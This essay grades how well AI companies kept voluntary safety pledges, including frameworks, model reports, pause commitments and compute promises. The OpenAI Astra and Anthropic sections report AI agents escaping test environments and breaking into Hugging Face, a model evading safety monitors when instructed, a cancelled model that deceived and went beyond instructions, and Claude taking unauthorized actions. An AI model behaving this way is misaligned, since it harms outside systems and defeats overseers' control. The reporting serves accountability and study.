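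The companies that missed the deadline did not catch up later, unlike the slower carmakers with automatic braking. Four more organizations signed after Seoul, and two of them published frameworks, bringing the total number of published frameworks to twelve. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed twelve in December 2025. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had no published framework in June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline. Nobody had agreed to publish each signatory's progress every year, and no customer was waiting for a framework.

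A company could satisfy the Seoul text with a weak framework, so keeping the promise may mean little. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores all twelve frameworks on how well they would identify and control severe risks. The current median is 18 percent, and a company that combined the best practices of all its peers would score 54 percent. The wording is often too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had done it. The Midas Project also criticized risk thresholds as too vague, and gave its highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic.

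### What the White House signatories disclosed

The White House commitments are hard to grade directly because they set no deadlines and define few terms. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and three colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the official wording. Each of the sixteen companies got a point for an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count.

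OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points, or 83 percent. Apple scored lowest, with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The average is 52 percent in the paper's abstract but 53.3 percent in the results section of the journal version. The company scores listed in that section total 252 of 480 points, or 52.5 percent, so "about 52 percent" is the better figure.

Palantir seems to account for most of the discrepancy. The paper's tables give it full marks for protecting model weights, but the text lists it among the companies that scored zero. That would also explain why the average for this commitment is 17 percent in the abstract and 22.9 percent in the results, since the difference is three points out of 48. The lower figure fits the paper's statement that eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks.

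Protecting model weights was the weakest of the eight commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest on it, with two of the three points each, and only Anthropic mentioned a program to detect threats from insiders. Rewarding outsiders who report flaws was the second weakest, at 34 percent.

A low score can mean that a company did nothing or that it took action but did not disclose it. Companies did not promise to publish what they did under seven of the eight commitments, and describing their defenses in detail may help a thief. A zero for protecting model weights therefore should not be judged as either a kept or a broken promise. The commitment to report publicly is different because a company breaks it by not reporting. By the researchers' standard, even OpenAI missed two of the seven points for reporting because it did not adequately describe its model's limitations or appropriate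 uses.

High scores can also be misleading. The average for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92 percent, partly because companies that make no such models received the points automatically. All sixteen companies got a point for joining a forum to share information because they belonged to a government-run consortium, but Wang and colleagues could not establish that members share information about risks there. Meta got its point for child protection because it works with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platform prevents the detection of some abuse.

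The scoring also required much judgment. Two of the researchers scored every entry separately and agreed on 363 of 480, or 76 percent, before the whole team settled the rest. If each had awarded points about half the time, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.51, a modest level for yes-or-no questions. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the wording of the commitments, which leaves unclear, for example, how much a company must do to "protect children".

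The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 43 to 45 percent, depending on Palantir's score. Signing early probably did not cause the gap. Inflection signed on the same day as the rest of the first group but scored 37 percent, no better than several companies in the second group. The other six early signatories are the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. The researchers suspect that the commitments suited the first group's businesses better. For example, a company that mostly builds on other companies' models has few model weights to protect.

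The scores cannot show whether signing changed anything. Every company reported what its models could do, for instance, but that is also advertising.

Critics who looked at how well companies did the work were less impressed. A year after the first signing, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quoted the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, who said most companies were technically meeting most commitments, often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders for finding flaws but excluded jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether a model could copy itself, although the commitments specifically mention that ability. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking skills, which could be considered a precursor to self-copying.

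The same article cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI squeezed its internal testing of GPT-4o into one week. An OpenAI whistleblower said staff planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to launch. A checklist of whether companies test their models would still show that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives a newer and broader picture. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and organized it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside reviewers then graded each company in each area against an absolute standard, and the institute averaged their grades. Three of the areas bear most directly on testing and disclosure:

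| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | D | No |
| xAI | F | D- | D | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- | No |
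| Mistral | F | F | F | D- | No |

These grades measure safety practice, so they are a poor guide to which companies keep their word. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud got low marks for safety frameworks, but unlike Mistral, neither had promised one in Seoul. The reviewers also criticized four companies for weakening earlier promises to pause development, which is relevant to whether they keep their word.

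The institute is not a neutral judge. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that it has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. This affects the method in the information-sharing area. Two of the ten indicators there are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organized, so a company could be entirely open about its models and still lose marks on both.

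The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may have given reviewers more to give them credit for. Readers cannot separate these explanations using the published grades, because the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential and lets reviewers choose their own weights.

Mistral objected that the index penalizes open models, whose weights anyone can download. It told Axios that its customers decide how to deploy its models and can add the safety controls they need, and that outside scrutiny of open models is a check on a few powerful companies. The objection is partly fair, since four of the bottom five companies are known for open models and a developer cannot monitor a model running on someone else's computers. But a company can still test a model before releasing its weights and can publish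 a safety framework, so the objection does not excuse Mistral's lack of a framework.

The ranking is most useful for broad comparisons. Two questionable indicators can't explain a gap as large as the one between Anthropic and Mistral. But OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, on a scale where an A is worth 4, and a difference that small could easily depend on who was on the panel.

### Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

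Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 was a clear test of the White House commitment to publish model reports. The dates and company statements for this case and the OpenAI case below are the commonly reported ones, and readers who rely on either grade should check them against the companies' own posts.

Google released the model on March 25 without a safety report. It called the release "experimental", but within a week anyone could use the model for free. In mid-April, Google published a short model card, which critics said had little detail on dangerous capabilities. It published a fuller technical report in June, when it declared the model generally available.

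Google had promised reports for "all new significant model public releases" within the scope of the commitments. Gemini 2.5 Pro led a widely used public ranking when it came out, so both the July and September wordings covered it. The reports were supposed to cover safety evaluations, limitations, effects on society and the results of adversarial testing.

Google maintained that an experimental release did not yet need a model card. In August 2025, an open letter from about 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, which also require public transparency. Google replied that it was meeting those commitments.

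Google kept the promise if the White House text is read literally, because the text sets no date and Google did eventually publish a report. But if the promise is judged by its purpose, Google broke it, publishing the first document about three weeks late and the full one about twelve weeks late. People need a safety report when they start using a model, and they had reason to expect one because Google had published technical reports alongside earlier Gemini launches. Google's reading would also let a company delay a report as long as it labeled the product "experimental", even if millions of people could use it.

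Google will probably publish a report on a new model, but perhaps not in time for a business that is deciding on release day whether to adopt it.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to date to the problem over the next four years. Computing power is scarce and expensive for AI companies, so the pledge looked like a credible sign that OpenAI was serious.

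The promise was smaller than it sounded because the team's 20 percent share applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company has since bought far more. If that pool was 100 units and OpenAI used 1,000 units in total over the four years, the team's 20 units would be 2 percent of the total. OpenAI also set no schedule. At an even pace, the team would have received about 4 of its 20 units in the first ten months, but OpenAI could have given it nothing until the last year and still kept the promise.

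The team lasted ten months, until both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The same month, Fortune reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that the team never came close to receiving 20 percent.

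That summer, after U.S. senators asked about its safety work, OpenAI said it had committed at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety over several years, and that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company. Under this version, OpenAI promises more computing power, because the 20 percent is not limited to what it had secured in 2023. But "safety" can include testing products and filtering harmful content, which OpenAI would have to do anyway to sell ChatGPT. The 2023 announcement had described the team's work as additional to that kind of safety work.

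The grade is "revised" rather than "broken" because OpenAI changed the terms of its four-year commitment, which runs until July 2027, but still has time to devote the computing power it originally promised to alignment research. The distinction hardly matters to a researcher who joined the team because of that computing power.

OpenAI is not known to have published how much computing power it has spent on safety under either version of its promise. Checking the original version would require knowing how much computing power the company had secured by July 2023 and how much it has since used for research on controlling systems smarter than people. Checking the 2024 version would also require a definition of safety work, written before anyone counts the computing hours.

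## AI companies' promises to pause or hold back models

An AI company's promise to halt a model whose safeguards are not ready is worth much more, if the company keeps it, than a promise to publish a safety report, because a report takes some work but halting could lose the company its lead. Anthropic made a promise to halt in 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026, never having had to pause under it. It delayed its next model anyway in November 2026. OpenAI still had a rule about halting development in the summer of 2026, when it built a model dangerous enough for the rule to matter.

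### How a safety framework works

A safety framework sets out in four steps how a company will respond to a dangerous capability. The company names a capability threshold, which is something a model could do that would call for extra safeguards. It tests new models for that ability. If a model has it, the company must have the safeguards in place. If they are missing, the company must hold the model back or stop developing it.

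OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies these steps to biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. These are the rules for hacking:

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The model automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits important software flaws automatically | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal |
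| Safeguards | Security against theft, plus protection against misuse before outside release and against unauthorized actions by the model before large-scale internal use | Enough to "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development as well as at release |
| If safeguards are missing | No release | "Halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard |

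OpenAI first runs automated tests and compares the results with warning scores it set in advance. If the results are unclear, it can ask experts for a longer study. An internal Safety Advisory Group then recommends what to do, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Outsiders may test the model or give advice, but they have no vote.

The testing step is the least reliable. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such a trial ends, more powerful models are available. A company may therefore be able to avoid a pause just by remaining unsure, unless it treats serious doubt as if the model had crossed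 the threshold. Anthropic says it has done this, adding the safeguards as a precaution.

### Anthropic's pledge from 2023 to 2026

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter rules for more capable models. It committed Anthropic to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build them before it could follow the safety procedures they required. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to specify them once it knew more about the models that would need them.

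Anthropic lists eight versions up to May 2026:

| Version | In force from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | Introduced the duty to pause |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Made the rules more flexible and moved testing from every three months to every six |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Added and split thresholds for weapons and AI research |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Narrowed the ASL-3 security standard |
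| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Replaced the duty to pause with public goals and risk reports |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Stated that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Let the trust that oversees Anthropic request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Revised the threshold for chemical and biological weapons |

Anthropic's early record under the policy was good but imperfect. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and had not designed the tests in one area to provide the safety margin the policy required. It judged the risk from these lapses minimal. An outsider would probably never have found them, so the admission counts in the company's favor. In response to the late tests, Anthropic doubled the time allowed between rounds.

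The policy had its most important test in May 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 and could not rule out that the model had crossed a weapons threshold. Anthropic put the ASL-3 safeguards in place, including classifiers, programs that scan requests and answers and block dangerous ones. That deserves the grade "kept". But eight days before the launch, Anthropic had changed the security half of ASL-3. The safeguards no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders or employees working for a foreign state, whereas the policy had previously explicitly excluded only the most sophisticated state-backed insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it weakened the requirement to protect against insiders.

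Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest safeguards are now among the industry recommendations. Anthropic also agreed to publish its goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and to release a Risk Report every three to six months. News reports at the time said Anthropic still promised to delay development under narrow conditions, which depend partly on whether it is ahead of its competitors. In April, after readers asked for clarification, the company added that it may pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, whereas it previously had a duty to pause.

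The pledge is graded "revised" because Anthropic publicly changed it before concluding that any model required a pause. The change took effect the day it was announced. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". So Anthropic rewrote the rule as its models approached the point where it would have applied.

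The same February statement contains a smaller promise that Anthropic kept. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to publishing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published the one for Opus 4.6. By April 2 it had also met two of its new Roadmap goals, though one was only to launch some ambitious security research projects. It replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

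### Was the pledge binding?

Critics charged, with good evidence, that Anthropic's staff had presented the policy as binding when they wanted people to trust the company. In October 2023, while campaigners were calling for a general moratorium, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger publicly described policies of this kind as "pauses done right". Anthropic also said it wanted the policy to be a "forcing function" for its own staff, which implies a binding rule. An engineer choosing an employer, or a campaigner deciding whether to press for a law, could reasonably have taken the policy as a promise. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who worked on version 3.0, accepted that people could easily have got that impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it.

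Anthropic answers that it always planned to revise the policy as it learned more. It gives three reasons for revising it in 2026: the tests were more ambiguous than it had expected, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to build. For example, the research organization RAND says protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the upper levels loosely enough to meet them easily. It says this would have undermined the spirit of the policy, so it chose to admit the problem instead.

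Revising a commitment openly is better than evading it quietly, because people can see what changed. Anyone who read the new policy after February 24 could tell whether the old duty still applied, and anyone relying on that duty could make other plans. A company that had instead weakened the definition of ASL-4 would have technically kept its pledge but misled more people.

The argument from impossibility is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic's original policy said the company would pause if it could not build the safeguards. Such a pause would be expensive, perhaps ruinously so, but a company can always stop training a model. Anthropic also says it recognized when it wrote the policy that some of the later safeguards would probably be beyond any single company. It hoped governments would help by then.

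The better argument is that pausing alone would have done no good. In June 2026, Anthropic said a worldwide slowdown would probably be a good thing but warned that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Anthropic Calls for Pause of Global AI Development*. That may well be right, but it was also a reasonable worry in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge and recruited people who believed in it.

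### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI's rule faced a harder test in the summer of 2026. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's AI agents escaped from their test environments at least three times in three weeks. One group broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Then a different model, Astra, did so well on hacking tests that OpenAI announced it could not rule out that the model had Critical ability.

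| 2026 | What OpenAI did | What its framework required |
|---|---|---|
| By early August | Began a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on models meant for release | No halt |
| August 7 | Paused work on Astra that did not meet new security controls | Extra safeguards for a model forecast to be Critical; a full halt if it was Critical and OpenAI had not yet specified a Critical standard |
| August 28 | Restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra | Safeguards sufficient for development |
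| September 1 | Declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient | A finding of this kind before release |
| September 3 | Began to release GPT-6 Astra | Published test results, safeguards and reasons |

The two-week halt, the best-known part of the episode, followed the Hugging Face break-in, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The Critical threshold did not cause it. The dates support this account. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the halt in the past tense on August 18, so it must have begun by about August 4. OpenAI did not reach its conclusion about Astra until the night of August 6, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The halt is evidence that OpenAI will slow down after a serious accident, but not strong evidence about whether it obeys its thresholds.

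Under decisions made on August 7, OpenAI restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, encrypted its weights more strongly, and began monitoring everything it did as an agent. It stopped only the work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls. Constantin judged that these steps followed the framework's rules.

Whether OpenAI went far enough depends on when its duty to halt began. OpenAI can argue that the duty began only when Astra was found to be Critical, on September 1. The new controls were already in place by then, so on this reading it never had to stop all development. A stricter reading dates the duty from August 6, because a company that cannot rule out a danger should act as if the danger exists. On that reading, OpenAI continued work on Astra while it was still defining its security requirements over the following weeks. It published an account of the safeguards required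 for Critical abilities four days after restarting the large training run.

The literal grade is "kept", but the purposive grade is "partly kept" because the rule was meant to prevent a company from developing a Critical model under improvised safeguards. OpenAI did, however, hold back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28. Heath (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed the delay to "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that models were not behaving as intended. The company also estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of whatever it monitors.

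OpenAI's 2025 framework said the company expected to update the text before any of its models reached the Critical level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from that year, pointed out that the responses to Critical thresholds were "not yet specified". In August 2026 OpenAI said it would revise the framework, but on September 1 it was still judging Astra by the 2025 definition. The forecast is graded "broken". It mattered more than most missed forecasts because the update was supposed to settle in advance the questions that OpenAI had to answer in a hurry.

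The release complied with the text of OpenAI's policy, which allows the release of a model rated Critical if OpenAI finds the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI offered evidence that they were. In a test of attempts to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests modeled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56 percent of the time when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did. OpenAI first gave the model to a limited set of organizations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and restricted its strongest hacking tools to a small group of testers.

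OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra, says that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded, even in certain sabotage tasks. Since monitoring was one of the main safeguards, a stricter company might have waited longer than the 27 days between the first public warning and the release. But OpenAI disclosed the weakness at release, so its customers could take it into account, unlike Google's customers when Gemini 2.5 Pro came out without a report.

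As with Waymo's return to the freeways, the company that wanted to resume decided when it was safe. The phrase "sufficiently minimize" has no numerical threshold. OpenAI could have broken the rule by skipping the assessment or ignoring its result, but outsiders would have trouble showing that it had judged too generously.

### The model OpenAI cancelled

On September 28, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. The public first learned of the cancellation from a Wall Street Journal report earlier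 that day.

Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was expensive for OpenAI, which had planned to launch the model in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that the company expected it to be much better at completing tasks without human help. Customers would have paid for that ability, which was closely related to the trait that made the model risky.

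The cancellation went at least as far as the framework required, and perhaps further. If GPT-6.1 Astra was also Critical, as a more capable successor presumably would be, OpenAI needed adequate protection against the model acting on its own. A low rate of deception is one way to show such protection, and effective monitoring is another. OpenAI could have argued that its monitors would catch whatever the model did wrong, but it did not release the model on that basis.

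OpenAI's decision to cancel a release also makes the September 3 release easier to defend. If OpenAI had approved every model it assessed, its finding that Astra's safeguards were sufficient would be weak evidence that they were. But this is only one rejection, and cancelling a release does not by itself stop a company from using the model internally.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind and Meta have also rewritten their frameworks, with less public debate. The descriptions here are based on common reports of what the frameworks contain, so anyone relying on a particular clause should check it in the current text.

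Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as published in May 2024, said that if a model reached a dangerous level before suitable protections existed, the response might include pausing its release or further development. Because of the word "might", this commitment is much weaker than Anthropic's original duty, and a company can hardly break it. The February 2025 version added recommended security levels and a section on models that deceive their operators. In September 2025 Google added the risk of models that manipulate people on a large scale. It also extended its safety reviews to some models used only inside the company, which is important because the accidents of 2026 happened during internal use. Google has mostly widened the list of dangers it looks for, without making a firmer promise to stop when it finds one.

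In its first framework, from February 2025, Meta said it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce, and would not release one that posed a high risk. But a model reached the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so Meta's model might not count if a criminal could do the same harm with another company's. By April 2026 Meta had replaced this framework with what it calls an Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which also covers the loss of human control over a model.

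Google's case shows why a tally of weakened promises, like the one by the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, can mislead. A company that never made firm promises has little to weaken, so it can look steadier than one that promised a great deal and partly backed down.

### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

Anthropic's conduct after February would have surprised many readers of version 3.0. In July it disclosed three incidents in which its models had taken unauthorized actions. It then paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. It also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set criteria before going back, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some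 AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry credited these pauses, and OpenAI's, to Pacing the Frontier, an open letter that both companies had endorsed. A commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher welcomed the pauses but asked the companies to act "proactively" next time, before losing control of a model.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay that he said was proactive. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out proposals for legislation along with steps the company was taking voluntarily. Press coverage sometimes ran these steps together, but they apply to different models:

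| Step | What it applies to | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delayed by at least six weeks, from November to January | The next generation, which does not exist yet | January 2027, or later if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress |
| General release paused | New frontier models | When Anthropic's misuse classifiers meet its standard |
| 14-day wait before using a model for research on improving later models | Each new model that "advances the frontier" | After 14 days; the rule itself is an experiment |

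Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next frontier Claude model to January, which does not affect the models already on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text and other data. Amodei said Anthropic wanted time to protect its model weights better and improve the new model's alignment. The company had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

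Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, and had already moved dozens.

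Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more powerful model could help build the next one. Anthropic's own trial sets the wait at 14 days. If a company finished four such models a year, the proposed law would keep the newest one out of this research for 240 to 360 days of the year, compared with 56 under Anthropic's trial. Anthropic's researchers can presumably use the previous model while they wait. The company also appears to decide for itself which models advance the frontier.

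Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened that day, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). In August, Heath had found it hard to imagine a listed company making a move like OpenAI's without a strong market reaction. If he expected a fall, the rise in Anthropic's shares suggests that holding back a model may hurt a company's share price less than executives fear. But one morning's trading is weak evidence. Investors may have been buying because of weekend rumors that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. They may also have read the delay as a sign that the next model would be very powerful.

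The rise also weakens the delay as a signal, because the more a pause pleases investors, the less it shows that the company is willing to sacrifice anything for safety. Anthropic had just raised $81 billion in its stock offering (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), so it could afford to wait. It was also under pressure, as more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared days earlier that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

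Outsiders cannot yet judge the result, because only Anthropic knows when in November it had meant to start pretraining, whether its computers and data would have been ready, and what its classifiers must achieve before releases resume. A grader can still record two tests now. Pretraining should not begin before January 1, 2027, and when it does, Anthropic should be able to say what improved during the delay. If pretraining starts on time and Anthropic reports no improvements, the delay will look more like a scheduling change.

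### Separate grades for pledges and conduct

Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause and then paused. Anyone judging the company only by the dropped pledge would have wrongly expected it to press ahead in both the summer and the fall of 2026. The November announcement, taken alone, could lead readers to trust the company's next written promise too much. A single reliability score would combine these facts and predict neither whether the company will pause nor whether it will keep a written promise.

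The two grades also matter to different people. A lawmaker deciding whether voluntary rules can replace a statute needs to know whether such rules last until following them becomes expensive, and Anthropic's rule did not. A business planning around the release of a new model needs to know what the company does when its tests go badly. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have recently shown that they will delay or cancel a product when that happens.

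A company's conduct is harder to rely on when no pledge backs it. Anthropic would break no promise if it decided in January that its safeguards were good enough, or if it never delayed a model again. Amodei calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that if Anthropic came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". That commitment depends on the company's own belief, which no test result could establish, so nobody outside could show that Anthropic had broken it.

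A log of a company's conduct should record what it stopped, for how long, what prompted the pause and who decided when to resume. OpenAI's two-week halt and Anthropic's summer pauses followed accidents, but Anthropic says its November delay did not, so that delay is better evidence of how the company might act on a warning. The log should also record what the company kept doing, since OpenAI continued smaller-scale training after its halt and Anthropic kept selling its existing models.

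The pledge that Anthropic withdrew would have required a pause for as long as the safeguards were inadequate, possibly for years. The companies that paused training in 2026 planned to stop for weeks and expected to resume. Those pauses are reasonable grounds for expecting another delay of similar length after another bad test, but not for expecting either company to stay stopped while a competitor overtakes it.

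## Whether outsiders can check

If companies weigh the chance that outsiders will discover a breach, those that outsiders check should keep their word more often than those that nobody checks. There are too few commitments about driverless cars and AI models to test this, but there are thousands of environmental pledges, and researchers have compared many of them with measured pollution.

### A pledge that nobody inspected

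American chemical companies created the Responsible Care program in October 1989, when the industry's reputation was still suffering from the accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Every member of the main trade association had to take part. The program's codes listed more than 100 management practices but let each company choose its own pollution targets. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. No outsider had to verify it, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

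King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, could test the program because American factories have had to report their toxic emissions to the government since 1987. They followed 3,606 factories owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, estimated what a factory of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each factory by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

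Companies that polluted heavily for their size and sector were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than nonmembers. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while nonmembers sped up. King and Lenox suspect that membership worked as a "smoke screen", letting heavy polluters benefit from other members' good reputation because outsiders could not tell them apart.

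The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox compared each company with its own record, the difference between members and nonmembers was no longer statistically significant. But that comparison depends only on companies that joined or left during the period, and relatively few did. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

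### Programs with and without monitors

Darnall and Sides (2008) pooled earlier evaluations of voluntary environmental programs. They are usually reported as finding that participants improved less than nonparticipants and that programs whose members monitored themselves did worst, though this summary is worth checking against the paper before relying on it. The finding suggests that outside monitoring helps, but not that monitored participants improved more than companies that never joined. Responsible Care is among the most studied of these programs, so this result probably overlaps with King and Lenox's.

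Better evidence for outside checks comes from ISO 14001, an international standard for how companies manage their environmental effects. Independent auditors certify that companies meet it. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* covers thousands of American factories and finds that the standard attracted companies that were already cleaner than average, and that they improved further after adopting it. Responsible Care had attracted dirtier companies. A plausible reason for the difference is that heavy polluters gain less from joining a program that requires an independent audit.

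The chemical industry eventually moved the same way. By 2002 it had added a mandatory security program with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later concluded that the more successful programs often use third parties to check compliance, but he also listed pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation as necessary.

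### Targets that disappeared

In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) followed 1,041 companies with emissions targets due in 2020. Their data came from the annual survey by CDP, a nonprofit that collects climate disclosures. They included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered most of a company's emissions from its own operations or from the energy it bought.

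Of the companies, 633 (61 percent) reported achieving their targets and 88 (8.5 percent) reported failing. The other 320 (31 percent) had not reached their targets when they last mentioned them, and never reported the final outcome. Counting only the reported outcomes would give a success rate of 88 percent (633 out of 721).

Some of the 320 companies had replaced their old target with a more ambitious one. Finnair didn't mention its 2020 target in that year's financial statements, but by then it had new targets for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Many of the others were probably hiding a miss. Jiang and colleagues checked the emissions of the companies whose missing targets had promised an absolute cut, and found that 63 percent would have failed. If that share held for all 320, about 290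 companies in the whole sample missed their targets, or 28 percent rather than 8.5 percent. The pandemic explains little of this, since only 15 percent of the disappearances happened in 2020.

The 61 percent is generous in another way. A company that met one target and silently dropped another counts as having achieved its targets.

The media covered only three of the 88 failures, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan. All three companies had admitted the miss in their sustainability reports. Of the companies that missed their targets and whose reports the researchers found, only a third did so. In the days around the articles, shares in Kraft Heinz fell by roughly 6 percent and shares in FedEx by roughly 4 percent, relative to what the market would predict. These two cases are weak evidence that press coverage hurts companies that admit missing a target. Across all the failures,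 Jiang and colleagues found no significant effect on share prices, media sentiment or environmental ratings, although announcing a target had improved both sentiment and ratings.

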